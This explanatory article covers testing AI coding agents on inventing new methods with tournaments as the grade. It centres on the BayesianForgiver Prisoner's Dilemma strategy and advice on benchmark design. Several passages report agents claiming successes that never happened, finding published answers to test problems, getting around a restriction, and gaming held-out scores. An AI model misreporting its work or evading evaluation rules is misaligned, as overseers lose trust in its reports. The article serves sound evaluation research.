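# Testing AI coding agents on inventing new methods, with tournaments as the judge

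## What does it mean to test an agent on open-ended research?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to write, run and revise code by itself. The usual test is a task with a known answer, such as a bug that a programmer has already fixed, together with checks that the repaired program passes. Open-ended research has no known answer, because neither the person trying to invent a better algorithm nor the judge can describe it beforehand. The task therefore sets a goal and a measure of success but doesn't specify a method. One way to grade the result is a tournament in which the agent's program competes against programs that people wrote earlier, and its placing is its grade.

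### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own responds to one text prompt with text and then stops, with no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. To repair a program, the model needs a harness, which is an ordinary program that opens the files, runs the code and shows the model what happened. For example, the model writes a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and puts the output into the model's next prompt, the model replies with an edit to a file, and the cycle continues until the model stops or hits a limit on time or money. Anthropic's glossary describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

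People use the word loosely, and de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, tried to pin it down with four conditions. There has to be a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a set of tools; some management of what text the model sees at each step, since a long job produces more output than the model can usefully read; and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. That control might be a spending limit, or a check in plain code that the tests really passed. De Macedo's reason for insisting on it is that an agent that hits an obstacle will sometimes report a success that never happened. (An *evaluation* harness is a different thing: the machinery that hands tasks to agents and grades them afterwards.)

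Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test score reflects the model and harness together. This is easy to forget when a results table lists only model names, but if an agent does badly at research, the harness may be at fault. Because of this concern, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated one of their experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with a different model in a different harness. They saw nearly all the same failures, which makes the harness a less likely cause in their case.

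### A closed task and an open-ended one

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p). It used to miss the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. A user reported the bug, a programmer fixed it, and the fix became the basis for one of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of coding agents. The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to grade it. It solves the problem only if every test passes, including those that failed on the old code and those that already passed.

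That is a closed task, because whoever set it knows what a right answer does. Closed tasks can still be faulty, and in this one the programmer's original change repaired three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent mentions only one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models often repaired the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models could not solve reliably and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

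*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 48 computer science research problems, includes an open-ended task on private information retrieval. This technique lets a client read one entry of a database without the server learning which one. A published system named QuarterPIR does this efficiently. The agent's job is to replace the server's method of answering a lookup, and it is free to redesign the client and the messages too. It succeeds if every lookup returns the right entry and its version sends less data per lookup than QuarterPIR, runs faster on every timing and uses less client memory. The agent chooses the method, so a design that the inventors of QuarterPIR never considered would pass if it met these criteria.

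"Open-ended" also has a narrower meaning. Kirgis and colleagues use it only for research in which no metric fixed in advance settles whether the work succeeded, and they call tasks with an automatic score "verifiable". By their standard, the QuarterPIR problem is not open-ended. Inventing a tournament entry does not fit neatly into either category, because a computer can score the finished program but not most of the thinking that led to it.

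### Four steps, unequally easy to score

To invent a method and prove it in competition, an agent surveys the existing solutions, identifies a gap (something they lack or do badly), implements a new approach to fill that gap, and tests it against established competitors.

Testing against competitors is the easiest of these to score, because it requires only the programs and a rule for who wins. The person running the evaluation can replay the matches as often as necessary, and doesn't need to trust the agent's account of them or understand how the programs work. Kirgis and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of such evaluations, grant that automatic scoring is objective, repeatable and cheap to scale, but think it only works where success reduces to metrics chosen beforehand.

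Implementation is also fairly easy to check. Tests can show whether a program runs and obeys the rules, though someone may have to read the code to see whether it matches its description. For surveys, Anthropic recommends checking that the cited sources support the claims and that the survey covers a list of key facts. An expert has to write that list, and it goes out of date.

Identifying a gap is the hardest part to test. If the examiners decide in advance which gap the agent should find, an agent that finds a different and better one scores nothing. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) makes the general point that an evaluation with a fixed target finding measures recovery rather than discovery. If the examiners don't specify a gap, they have to check the claim that no existing method fills the one the agent found, and that claim is only as reliable as the search behind it.

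The agent faces a similar difficulty. When it tunes a program, it can hill-climb by making a small change, keeping it if the score rises, and trying again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that hill-climbing can't produce a good set of hypotheses, because a hypothesis has no score until it has been turned into a working experiment. Even then, the score reflects both the idea and the quality of the code, so a trivial idea with well-tuned settings may beat a good idea in a clumsy program.

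Their own experiment suggests where agents fail. For each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, they gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the paper's central question. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions close to those the human authors had chosen, so a lack of ideas was apparently not the main problem. But the agents rejected those ideas after trying them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and both had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, these agents judged poorly whether an idea had received a fair trial, and a score for the final program would not have shown that.

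### Three ways to grade

The first option is to give the agent a fixed reference to beat. FrontierCS 2 uses a human reference, usually the code released with a paper. The judge compares the agent's version with this reference on a held-out test, which uses workloads the agent never saw while working.

Another is to have human experts or AI models review the work, sometimes against a written list of criteria. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses such a list to grade agents on 15 open scientific problems, and it tells the agents the grading conditions beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers to grade the agents' attempts as they would conference submissions.

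Researchers can also judge agents by tournament. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), agents write programs that compete with each other at games such as poker or a simulated tank battle, and revise them between rounds. A tournament's field is all of its entries, including any established competitors. In a round robin, every entry plays every other, and the organisers rank the field by average score or by a rating such as Elo, which turns wins and losses into one number per entry. An entry's placing can change just because another competitor enters, whereas a human reference stays fixed.

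### Good and new

Any of these grades can blur whether the method is good with whether it is new. We can measure how good a method is, but to establish that it is new we have to compare it with the prior art, which means everything people have already published or built.

The two diverged in one run of the QuarterPIR task. In the published system, every reply from the server carries one extra value for each group of entries in the database. The client needs only one of these values, to correct information left over from its previous lookup, but the server sends them all because a request for that one alone would reveal where the previous lookup went. An agent running the model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the whole set with two checksums, using the construction by which a RAID-6 disk array rebuilds two failed disks. Two checksums are enough to work out the missing value because the client's values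 can disagree with the server's in at most two groups, and the client knows which two. The replies shrank far more than in any other run that passed.

Neither of the benchmark's measures singled this out. A pass counts the same whether a run saves a few bytes or a great many, and an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher score with a much smaller saving. Mang and colleagues noticed the idea only because they read the code. (How new it is would be a further argument, since the checksums themselves are old and only their use here is unusual.)

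A paper can also be original but weak. Reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues marked quality and originality separately, and they gave one of the agents' papers 3 out of 4 for originality, 2 out of 4 for quality and a clear rejection. A tournament doesn't measure originality, so anyone could submit an exact copy of last year's champion under a new name and expect to place well.

### The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

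One small game has served for computer tournaments since around 1980, and it is also the game for which a coding agent devised a strategy named BayesianForgiver. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will do. The usual payoffs are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

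Defecting scores more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. In the iterated version, the same pair plays many rounds and remembers what happened, so a player can reward cooperation and punish defection. A strategy is then a rule that takes the history of the match and returns the next move. Steady cooperation also scores higher than taking turns exploiting each other, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5 points a round.

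Tit for Tat is about the simplest strategy that responds to its opponent. It cooperates in the first round, then copies the opponent's previous move. Over 200 rounds against a program that always defects, it loses the first round 0 to 5 and draws the rest at 1 point each, so it loses 199 to 204. Against a copy of itself, it scores 600. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has defected. It does well in tournaments by scoring highly in many cooperative matches.

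The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed this in two round-robin tournaments. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the first, for which he recruited mainly experts in game theory. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Matches lasted 200 moves, according to *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003). Tit for Tat won with the highest average payoff. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the second tournament. Its 62 entrants knew the results of the first but not how long a match would last, so they could not plan to defect on the final move. Tit for Tat won again. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was simple, never defected first, retaliated at once, forgave, and did not try to beat its opponent. *Reviving,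 reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran the surviving programs and found that Tit for Tat still won, though less dependably when the field of entrants changed.

The Axelrod library, or Axelrod-Python, is an open-source package for running such tournaments. It contains over 200 strategies, from classics such as Tit for Tat to some that researchers produced by machine learning, and anyone can contribute a new one. It also has tools for running matches and tournaments, analysing the results, and simulating populations in which successful strategies spread. According to Knight and colleagues, before the library existed, the code for many published strategies was missing or incomplete, and researchers often tested new strategies against small and unrepresentative sets of opponents. The library provides a ready-made set of opponents,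 and an agent can study them by reading the public code. The package's front page shows an example tournament among five strategies, including one that always cooperates and one that plays at random. Defector, which always defects, comes first by exploiting those two, and Tit for Tat comes third.

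## What happened when an agent had to invent a Prisoner's Dilemma strategy?

In December 2025 the programmer Matt Hodges gave Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, a single prompt asking it to study the 200-plus strategies in the Axelrod library and create a novel one that could compete with them. The agent had to work out what the existing strategies lacked. It created BayesianForgiver, which estimates how cooperative its opponent is and accounts for how reliable that estimate is.

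The library makes two of the four research steps cheap, the survey and the tournament. That left finding a gap and filling it.

Hodges wrote up the experiment and its results. He also submitted the strategy to the library's maintainers in a pull request (a public proposal to merge new code into a project) titled *Bayesian forgiver strategy* (2025). Hodges says there that Claude Code helped with both the idea and the code, and that he reviewed and edited the implementation and tests by hand. So the public version of BayesianForgiver isn't purely the agent's work, and outsiders can't easily tell which lines the agent wrote.

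### The gap

According to the pull request, the library had two gaps. None of its strategies used Bayesian modelling of the opponent, which means starting with a prior belief about the opponent and updating it by the rules of probability after every move. And the strategies that forgave defections used a fixed threshold or probability, no matter how much they had seen of the opponent.

For example, the library already had a strategy called Forgiver, which defects whenever its opponent has defected in more than 10% of the rounds so far. Generous Tit for Tat, another old strategy, forgives each defection with a fixed probability.

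Suppose one opponent has defected once in 5 rounds and another has defected 10 times in 50. Both have defected 20% of the time, so Forgiver defects against both. But the evidence is much weaker in the short match. A player that defects at random in only 5% of rounds will still defect at least once in the first five about 23% of the time, whereas it will almost never defect ten times in fifty. A rule that looks only at the percentage can't separate these cases, and BayesianForgiver can. (Whether nobody had filled this gap before is another matter, and the agent's claim covered only the library.)

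### How BayesianForgiver decides

BayesianForgiver plays as Tit for Tat does, except that it sometimes forgives a defection by cooperating in the next round.

To decide when to forgive, it keeps a Beta distribution over the opponent's cooperation rate. This is a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate, and two numbers, α and β, fix its shape. In Hodges's final code both start at 1, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the match begins. Each cooperation by the opponent adds 1 to α, and each defection adds 1 to β. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are then

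μ = α / (α + β)

σ = √( αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1)) )

The mean is the estimated cooperation rate. The standard deviation measures the uncertainty in it, and shrinks as the rounds go by. After a defection, BayesianForgiver forgives if

μ ≥ 0.45 + 2.5σ

and otherwise punishes. The 0.45 is the base threshold, and the 2.5 sets how far uncertainty raises it.

If an opponent has cooperated three times and defected twice, the distribution is Beta(4,3), with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.175. The threshold is 0.45 + 2.5 × 0.175, or 0.89. The mean is well below the threshold, so BayesianForgiver punishes. If the opponent has cooperated 70 times and defected 30 times, the distribution is Beta(71,31), with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.045. The threshold drops to 0.56, which is below the mean, so BayesianForgiver forgives.

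These two opponents differ in both their cooperation rates and how long the match has lasted. The table separates the two effects by adding an opponent that cooperates in exactly 70% of rounds, shown at several points in the match. In each row, the opponent has just defected.

| Rounds seen | Distribution | Mean | Deviation | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Beta(4,3) | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.89 | Punish |
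| 10 | Beta(8,4) | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.78 | Punish |
| 20 | Beta(15,7) | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.69 | Punish |
| 30 | Beta(22,10) | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.65 | Forgive |
| 100 | Beta(71,31) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.56 | Forgive |

From the tenth round on, the mean barely moves, and the response changes because the threshold falls. The uncertainty term adds 0.44 to the threshold after five rounds, 0.11 after a hundred, and about 0.08 by the end of a 200-round match. It therefore matters mostly in the first few dozen rounds. Later it changes the response only to opponents that cooperate about half the time, which the strategy would forgive under the base threshold alone but not with the term added.

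BayesianForgiver is cautious at the start. It forgives an opponent's first defection only after at least seven cooperative rounds. After six, the mean is 0.778, just below the threshold of 0.779.

### When forgiving pays

Forgiveness helps most against an opponent that retaliates. If an opponent playing Tit for Tat made one unprovoked defection in round 50, Tit for Tat would punish it in round 51 and the opponent would copy the punishment in round 52. The two would then take turns defecting until the end, averaging 2.5 points a round. BayesianForgiver forgives the defection, so both sides return to 3 points a round, a gain of 75 points over the remaining 150 rounds.

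Early in a match, BayesianForgiver's caution works against it. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects in the first round and then plays ordinary Tit for Tat. After one round BayesianForgiver has seen no cooperation, so it punishes, and the same cycle of retaliation begins. One of the tests in *create Bayesian Forgiver strategy* (Hodges, 2025), the record of his changes to the code, checks for this sequence in the first five rounds. Under the formula, the cycle continues for all 200 rounds, because an opponent that defects every other round keeps the mean just under 0.5 while the threshold stays above 0.5. BayesianForgiver finishes with 500 points, as Tit for Tat would. If it had forgiven the opening defection, it would have scored 597.

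BayesianForgiver also has a problem late in the match. Its Beta distribution assumes the opponent has a fixed probability of cooperating, so it counts every round equally and ignores the order of the moves. Against an opponent that cooperates for 100 rounds and then defects for 100, Tit for Tat loses one round to the betrayal, defects from then on, and ends with 399 points. BayesianForgiver has already counted 100 cooperations, so it keeps cooperating through 85 consecutive defections before the mean drops below the threshold, and it ends with 315 points.

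The strategy can score higher or lower than Tit for Tat, depending on the opponent. Against many opponents, the two score the same. If an opponent never defects first, the strategy has nothing to forgive, and if an opponent always defects, the strategy never forgives it. In both cases it plays the same moves as Tit for Tat.

### The tournaments

BayesianForgiver came ninth of 15 in Hodges's first tournament. The pull request describes a grid search that tried all 144 combinations of candidate settings and kept the best. This search produced the values 0.45 and 2.5 and the even starting point of α = β = 1. After tuning, BayesianForgiver came sixth of 15.

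Part of that improvement may be specific to the opponents. According to a comment in the code, the search maximised performance against common strategies for this game. If those were the same fourteen opponents, the search partly selected whichever of the 144 settings happened to suit them.

The sixth place also looks better than the scores justify. Each entry played 14 opponents for 200 turns each. The library doesn't count matches against a copy of oneself, as the worked example in its tutorial *Access tournament results* shows, so an entry's total covers 2,800 turns. BayesianForgiver led Tit for Tat by about 0.0006 points per turn, or less than 2 points over the whole tournament. One round of mutual defection in place of mutual cooperation costs 2 points, so a single round going differently would have reversed the order. I would call the two strategies level, at least against these opponents.

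Doing as well as Tit for Tat also means less than it did in 1980. *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post by one of the library's maintainers, describes a tournament among all the strategies then available, which it calls by far the largest ever held for this game. Tit for Tat did not win, which the post describes as unsurprising.

Hodges then entered BayesianForgiver against most of the library, and it came 93rd of 226. The library's index listed 244 strategies, including his own, so the field was not complete. Win-Stay Lose-Shift, a well-known strategy that repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1, came 108th.

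BayesianForgiver ranked 6th of 15 in the small field and 93rd of 226 in the large one, so its relative standing barely changed, from the top 40% to the top 41%. If the tuning had suited only the small field, it should have slipped further against so many opponents it had not met. Both results place it somewhat above the middle of the field.

Hodges said that this was not elite performance. The Axelrod-Python library project had published results from its own full tournament before BayesianForgiver existed. Strategies that researchers had optimised by computer, such as Evolved FSM 6 and PSO Gambler, took all of the top ten places. The winner scored 2.84 points per turn, the tenth 2.79 and the fiftieth 2.65. Adjacent entries in the top fifty were about 0.004 points per turn apart on average, more than six times BayesianForgiver's lead over Tit for Tat in the small tournament. The two tournaments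 had different fields, so this comparison is only a guide to scale.

A version of Generous Tit for Tat that forgives one defection in ten at random ranks fiftieth in that table. It uses only the opponent's last move. So a simple rule for forgiving can do quite well in a large field, and BayesianForgiver's rank alone doesn't show how much its more elaborate rule helped.

According to the pull request, the strategy is also resilient to noise, which in this game means that moves are sometimes flipped by accident. This is plausible because forgiving could stop an accidental defection late in a match from setting off repeated retaliation. A standard tournament has no noise, so it can't test this claim. The library project runs a separate tournament for that purpose, in which each move has a 5% chance of being flipped.

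### Offering it to the library

In the pull request, Hodges presented BayesianForgiver as something the library lacked. He gave no tournament ranking and didn't claim it was a champion. The review revealed two things about the code that the rankings could not have.

According to the pull request, all 32 tests passed. The library's automatic checks failed, however, because they require the tests to run every line of a new strategy, and the line that forgives a defection had never run. The tests covered cooperation with friendly opponents and punishment of hostile ones, but not forgiveness, which is the one thing that distinguishes BayesianForgiver from Tit for Tat. Hodges added the missing test the same day. In it, the opponent cooperates eight times and then defects. This gives a mean of 0.82, above the threshold of 0.73, so BayesianForgiver cooperates in the next round.

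The other problem was in the comments, the notes that explain a program to human readers. In the first version Hodges submitted, the comments described a strategy that was optimistic and more forgiving when uncertain. According to one comment, higher uncertainty meant a higher threshold, and therefore more forgiveness. Higher uncertainty did raise the threshold, but that made the strategy less forgiving, because a higher threshold is harder to clear. The code had always been cautious under uncertainty. Hodges corrected the comments three days later without changing the formula.

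The comments described a different strategy from the one in the code. To be optimistic under uncertainty, the program would have to subtract 2.5σ from the base threshold instead of adding it. With the other settings unchanged, that version would forgive the opening defection of Suspicious Tit for Tat and earn the 597 points instead of 500. Against an opponent that always defects, it would cooperate for five extra rounds and lose 5 points. These two matchups don't show which version would rank higher in a full tournament. The tournament scored only the code, so the comments could not affect the result, but a reader who trusted them would have credited that result to the opposite idea.

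The maintainer who reviewed the pull request pointed out the failed check and asked about changes to an automatically generated file. Neither comment was about whether the strategy was new or how well it played. On 15 December, five days after submitting it, Hodges closed the pull request unmerged. He explained that the maintainers were considering a later proposal, and that he wanted contributions to be accurate and productive and didn't want his own to be a distraction.

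### One run

These results come from one run by one person, with a model from 2025. A second run of the same prompt might have found a different gap or built a strategy that finished near the bottom, and one strategy isn't enough to estimate how much results would vary. The test also did not compare the agent with a person given the same library and amount of time. Hodges also chose the problem, and set out conditions that a problem should meet to suit this approach.

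The run does show that a 2025 agent, with some human editing, could turn a single prompt into a working strategy that had a stated rationale and placed respectably in a large field. Models have improved a great deal since then, but no one appears to have published a repeat with a 2026 model. A repeat would be easy to run because the library and its tournament code are public, though a newer model's training data might include descriptions of BayesianForgiver.

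## How should such a task be set up?

BayesianForgiver's results were hard to interpret, partly because it may have been tuned against the same opponents used to grade it, and partly because there was only one run. Whoever sets such a task can avoid both problems through decisions made before the agent starts, though most of these cost money or make the task less like real research.

### Choosing the problem

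Hodges named four conditions for a suitable problem: an objective metric, an existing corpus of solutions, room to iterate, and a constrained search space.

With an objective metric, a program can grade the work, but the agent gets no credit for anything the metric doesn't measure. For instance, points per turn don't measure how simple a strategy is, though Axelrod counted simplicity among Tit for Tat's strengths.

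A corpus gives the agent something to survey and the judge something to compare the result with. Without one, an agent could present a textbook method as its own invention, and it would face only the opponents that the organisers had time to write. But a public corpus was probably in the model's training data, so it is hard to keep any of it secret from the agent.

A task gives the agent room to iterate if experiments are quick and scores can still rise. If one experiment takes a week, the result mostly reflects the agent's first guess. If existing solutions are close to the best possible, a brilliant method and a mediocre one will score about the same. Choosing problems with quick experiments skews the test, though, because a lot of real research is slow.

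A constrained search space keeps entries comparable. Every Prisoner's Dilemma strategy has the same simple form, so the agent can't get sidetracked building infrastructure. But the constraint also limits what the agent can discover. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a mathematical bound. On one problem, every method lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem by hand so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a much larger improvement than the search had made on the original formulation.

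The organisers also decide how much code the agent has to write. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a program that generates research tasks in which this is adjustable. DiscoGen divides the code for training a model into modules, such as the loss function or the optimiser, and each task specifies which ones the agent can rewrite. In DiscoBench, a fixed set of these tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a valid solution in 71.3% of runs with one editable module and 40.5% with all of them editable. On a smaller set of quick tasks, the same model succeeded 92.4% of the time when it started from a working baseline and 75.4% when it started from empty functions. But the algorithms that started from a baseline often stayed close to it, so empty functions seem better for testing invention, even though more runs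 fail.

### Access to prior art

The agent can have the open web, a frozen copy of a library, or nothing.

Giving the agent the open web is closest to how researchers work, and it lets the agent search more than one library to check whether a method is new. But the web may also contain the answer. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes agents that found published solutions to test problems. NIST, the US standards institute, identified three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3 on 40 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark.

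Organisers can let agents use the web and record what they see. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that stores every query and the exact text the agent saw. Fresh agents then get the same pages and the same starting information, but can't take any new measurements. If a fresh agent reaches the original score, the original agent's experiments weren't needed to reach it. In two trials, neither of which used the web, none of 96 fresh agents reached the original score. That isn't very surprising, because the task was to fill in a table of how 16 versions of a machine-learning program perform, and the original agent had measured eight of them.

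A frozen library of prior work is probably the best default for a tournament task. Every agent gets the same material, and the organisers know what was in it. The agent can then claim only that its method is new relative to that library, as with BayesianForgiver. Giving the agent no prior work is simple, but the test then leaves out the literature survey, and much of the prior work was in the model's training data anyway.

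The organisers have to enforce any rule from outside the agent's environment. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills* shows why telling the agent to follow it isn't enough.

*Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents got around a restriction while pursuing their assigned tasks. An effect that had looked statistically significant disappeared once the researchers enforced the restriction where the agents couldn't reach it.

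Prior art can also come from the prompt. Gideoni and colleagues tested one system on a circle-packing problem. With its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, the system found the best known result in all three runs. Without the hints, it did so in one of three runs.

### Competitors and controls

The field needs the strongest known entries, because finishing first without facing them is weak evidence that a strategy is good. It also needs weak entries, because the best strategies in large tournaments gain part of their score by exploiting them. Computing time grows with the square of the number of entries. A round robin of 15 entries has 105 pairings, and one of 226 has 25,425. A handful of famous strategies would take the least time to run, but Knight and colleagues criticise such small, unrepresentative sets.

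At least one competitor should be an established method tuned as carefully as the agent tuned its own. Agents adjust their entries throughout a run, while established competitors usually come with settings chosen years ago, so a new entry can win through tuning alone.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning can do. They compared methods of improving the training program of a small language model, running each method three times with 24 hours of training time per run. The starting program had a prediction error of about 0.991 bits per byte. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite the code freely, reduced this to 0.9770. TPE, a tuning algorithm from 2011 that could only adjust 14 existing settings, reduced it to 0.9768. The difference between the two results is much smaller than the variation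 between repeated runs. Without the comparison to TPE, the agent's result would have looked like successful research. A newer model might well beat TPE, but showing that would still require the comparison.

Simple controls are useful for judging elaborate agent systems too. Gideoni and colleagues asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best one. With the same $20 budget, this method matched or beat a complex evolutionary system on four of nine mathematical problems. A version that showed the model some of its earlier programs matched or beat the system on six.

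A suitable control for BayesianForgiver would have been Generous Tit for Tat, with its probability of forgiving tuned by trying the same number of settings against the same opponents.

### Development and held-out opponents

If the agent can practise against every opponent used to grade it, it doesn't need a good general strategy. It could write a program that recognises each opponent from its first few moves and plays a stored reply. That program might win the tournament but do badly against a new opponent. The organisers should divide the opponents into a development set, which the agent can play any number of times, and a held-out set, which determines the grade.

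Replaying the matches with new random numbers doesn't achieve this. Goldie and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for a similar mistake, which is testing an algorithm on new examples from the same dataset the agent used to develop it. DiscoGen holds out whole datasets or simulated environments. It creates the code for the final test only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't find it.

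Each dataset in a research domain can serve for development, serve for the test or stay unused. With m modules, d datasets and b versions of the underlying code, the number of possible tasks is

6b(2ᵐ − 1)(3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

The 6 comes from three goals (performance, energy or speed) times two kinds of starting code. The first bracket counts the choices of editable modules, and the last counts the ways to divide the datasets with at least one on each side. Greenhouse gas prediction, with two modules, four datasets and one version of the code, gives 6 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks. The 14 domains together give about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of these come from one domain with 17 environments.

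DiscoBench is the small part of this that Goldie and colleagues use for evaluation. For each domain, it has one task per module and one in which every module is editable. They ran three open models on it, three times per task, and compared them with the standard code left unchanged:

| | Valid solutions | Elo, development | Elo, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged code | n/a | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
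| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |

The unchanged code led the best agent by 98 points on the development data and by 146 on the held-out data. This suggests the agent fitted its algorithms to the data it could see. However, GPT-OSS showed the opposite pattern, and all three models are weak by late 2026 standards.

A further experiment gives better evidence for separating development data from held-out data. Goldie and colleagues had a language model revise an agent's instructions 30 times, using results from between 1 and 30 different tasks. Instructions based on 5 tasks scored higher than those based on 30 on development data (1063 versus 1047) but lower on held-out data (978 versus 1067), so choosing between them by development scores alone would have meant picking the worse instructions.

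Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, applies the same principle to 29 machine-learning tasks. The agent has 24 hours, no internet access and unlimited submissions. After each submission, it sees its validation score and the time remaining. When a submission sets a new best validation score, the system also scores it on a hidden test but never shows the agent the result. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 was working on speeding up text generation on ordinary processors, and its hidden score fell at one point even though its validation score had risen.

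Held-out opponents take work to create and keep secret, and they don't catch everything. One project, *Automating ML for Science*, checks more than the final score.

According to *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent can raise its held-out score by dubious methods, so the researchers also audit the full transcript of every run. These audits still can't rule out subtler problems, such as an agent interpreting the task in whatever way suits it.

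### Feedback during the run

An agent needs feedback to iterate. A score after each attempt lets it improve, and complete match records also let it work out why it lost. More detailed feedback makes it easier for the agent to fit its entry to particular opponents, which is tolerable if the final opponents are different. FrontierCS 2 (Mang et al.) gives an intermediate amount of feedback. Its private judge returns a development score and the number of workloads that meet each target, but not the reference score.

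Frequent scores can encourage agents to tune settings instead of inventing methods. Bespoke Labs had a language model classify 200 rounds of work per agent. It labelled 55.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's rounds as only adjusting settings, compared with 7% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because Anthropic's models sometimes tried several variants privately before submitting one.

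Scores also need to be precise enough to choose between attempts. Gideoni and colleagues studied systems that design ways of combining several calls to a language model and score each design on three passes through a set of mathematics problems. When they repeated the evaluation ten times, the chosen designs scored lower, because the search had partly selected for luck. On the final test, the designs did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

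### Time and compute

Without a limit on budgets, the agent with the largest budget has an advantage unrelated to its ideas. But any limit favours some agents over others. In AutoResearchExam, GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours, and Claude Fable 5.1 did better after that. The leader in FrontierCS 2 also changes with the budget.

Bespoke Labs deals with this by scoring the whole run. It converts each result to a reward, where a trivial solution usually gets 0 and a strong reference solution usually gets 0.5. The final grade is the average hidden-test reward over time:

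AUARC = Σ rᵢΔtᵢ / T

Here rᵢ is the hidden-test reward of the submission with the best validation score so far, Δtᵢ is how long it remained the best, and T is the length of the run. In a 24-hour run, an agent that reaches 0.6 after 6 hours and stays there gets 0.6 × 18/24 = 0.45. One that has nothing until hour 18 and then reaches 0.8 gets 0.20, despite having the better method. Weighting by time makes sense for measuring how quickly agents improve. For a test of invention, it seems better to grade the final entry and publish the scores over time alongside it.

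The entry needs a time limit of its own, so that it can't win by doing vastly more computation per move than its opponents.

### How many runs?

Repeating the matches gives a more precise measure of how good one entry is. To measure how reliably an agent produces good entries, the organisers have to start it again from the same prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts. In the two trials by Ning and colleagues, fresh agents that could take measurements matched the original result in 9 of 30 attempts on one task and 16 of 30 on the other, so a single run of either could easily have been misleading.

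A few failed runs can't establish that an agent is unable to do something. If it fails all n runs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is still 26% for ten runs. But ten runs cost ten times as much as one. Mang and colleagues ran each agent once on each of 48 tasks, which gives a reasonable average across tasks but little information about any one of them.

A good score for one program is weaker evidence for the idea behind it than for the program itself, so a task may also need several implementations of each idea. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write many independent programs from the same written ideas for classifying data. Accuracy typically varied by about one percentage point between programs built on the same idea. The researchers then selected the best program from the idea with the best average. In two versions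 of the experiment, the selected programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 points, but new implementations of the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks accounted for most of the drop, so it may not be typical.

### What the agent should hand in

The agent should submit, along with its code, a survey that lists the relevant existing strategies and where to find the code for each. A judge can check those references, and an agent that skipped the reading will have trouble producing them.

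The agent should state the gap its method is meant to fill before it sees any results. Otherwise it can try fifty variants, keep the winner and then describe a gap that the winner fills. Ning and colleagues go further in their work on certifying discoveries and fix the task, budget, baseline and statistical analysis before the run begins. An agent may learn something halfway through that makes its original gap look unimportant, so it should be free to revise the statement as long as the organisers keep every dated version.

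When an agent claims its method is new, it should name the closest existing method and explain what differs. Someone can check a claim like "No strategy in this library models its opponent with a Beta distribution" by searching the code, unlike a vague claim such as "a new approach to cooperation."

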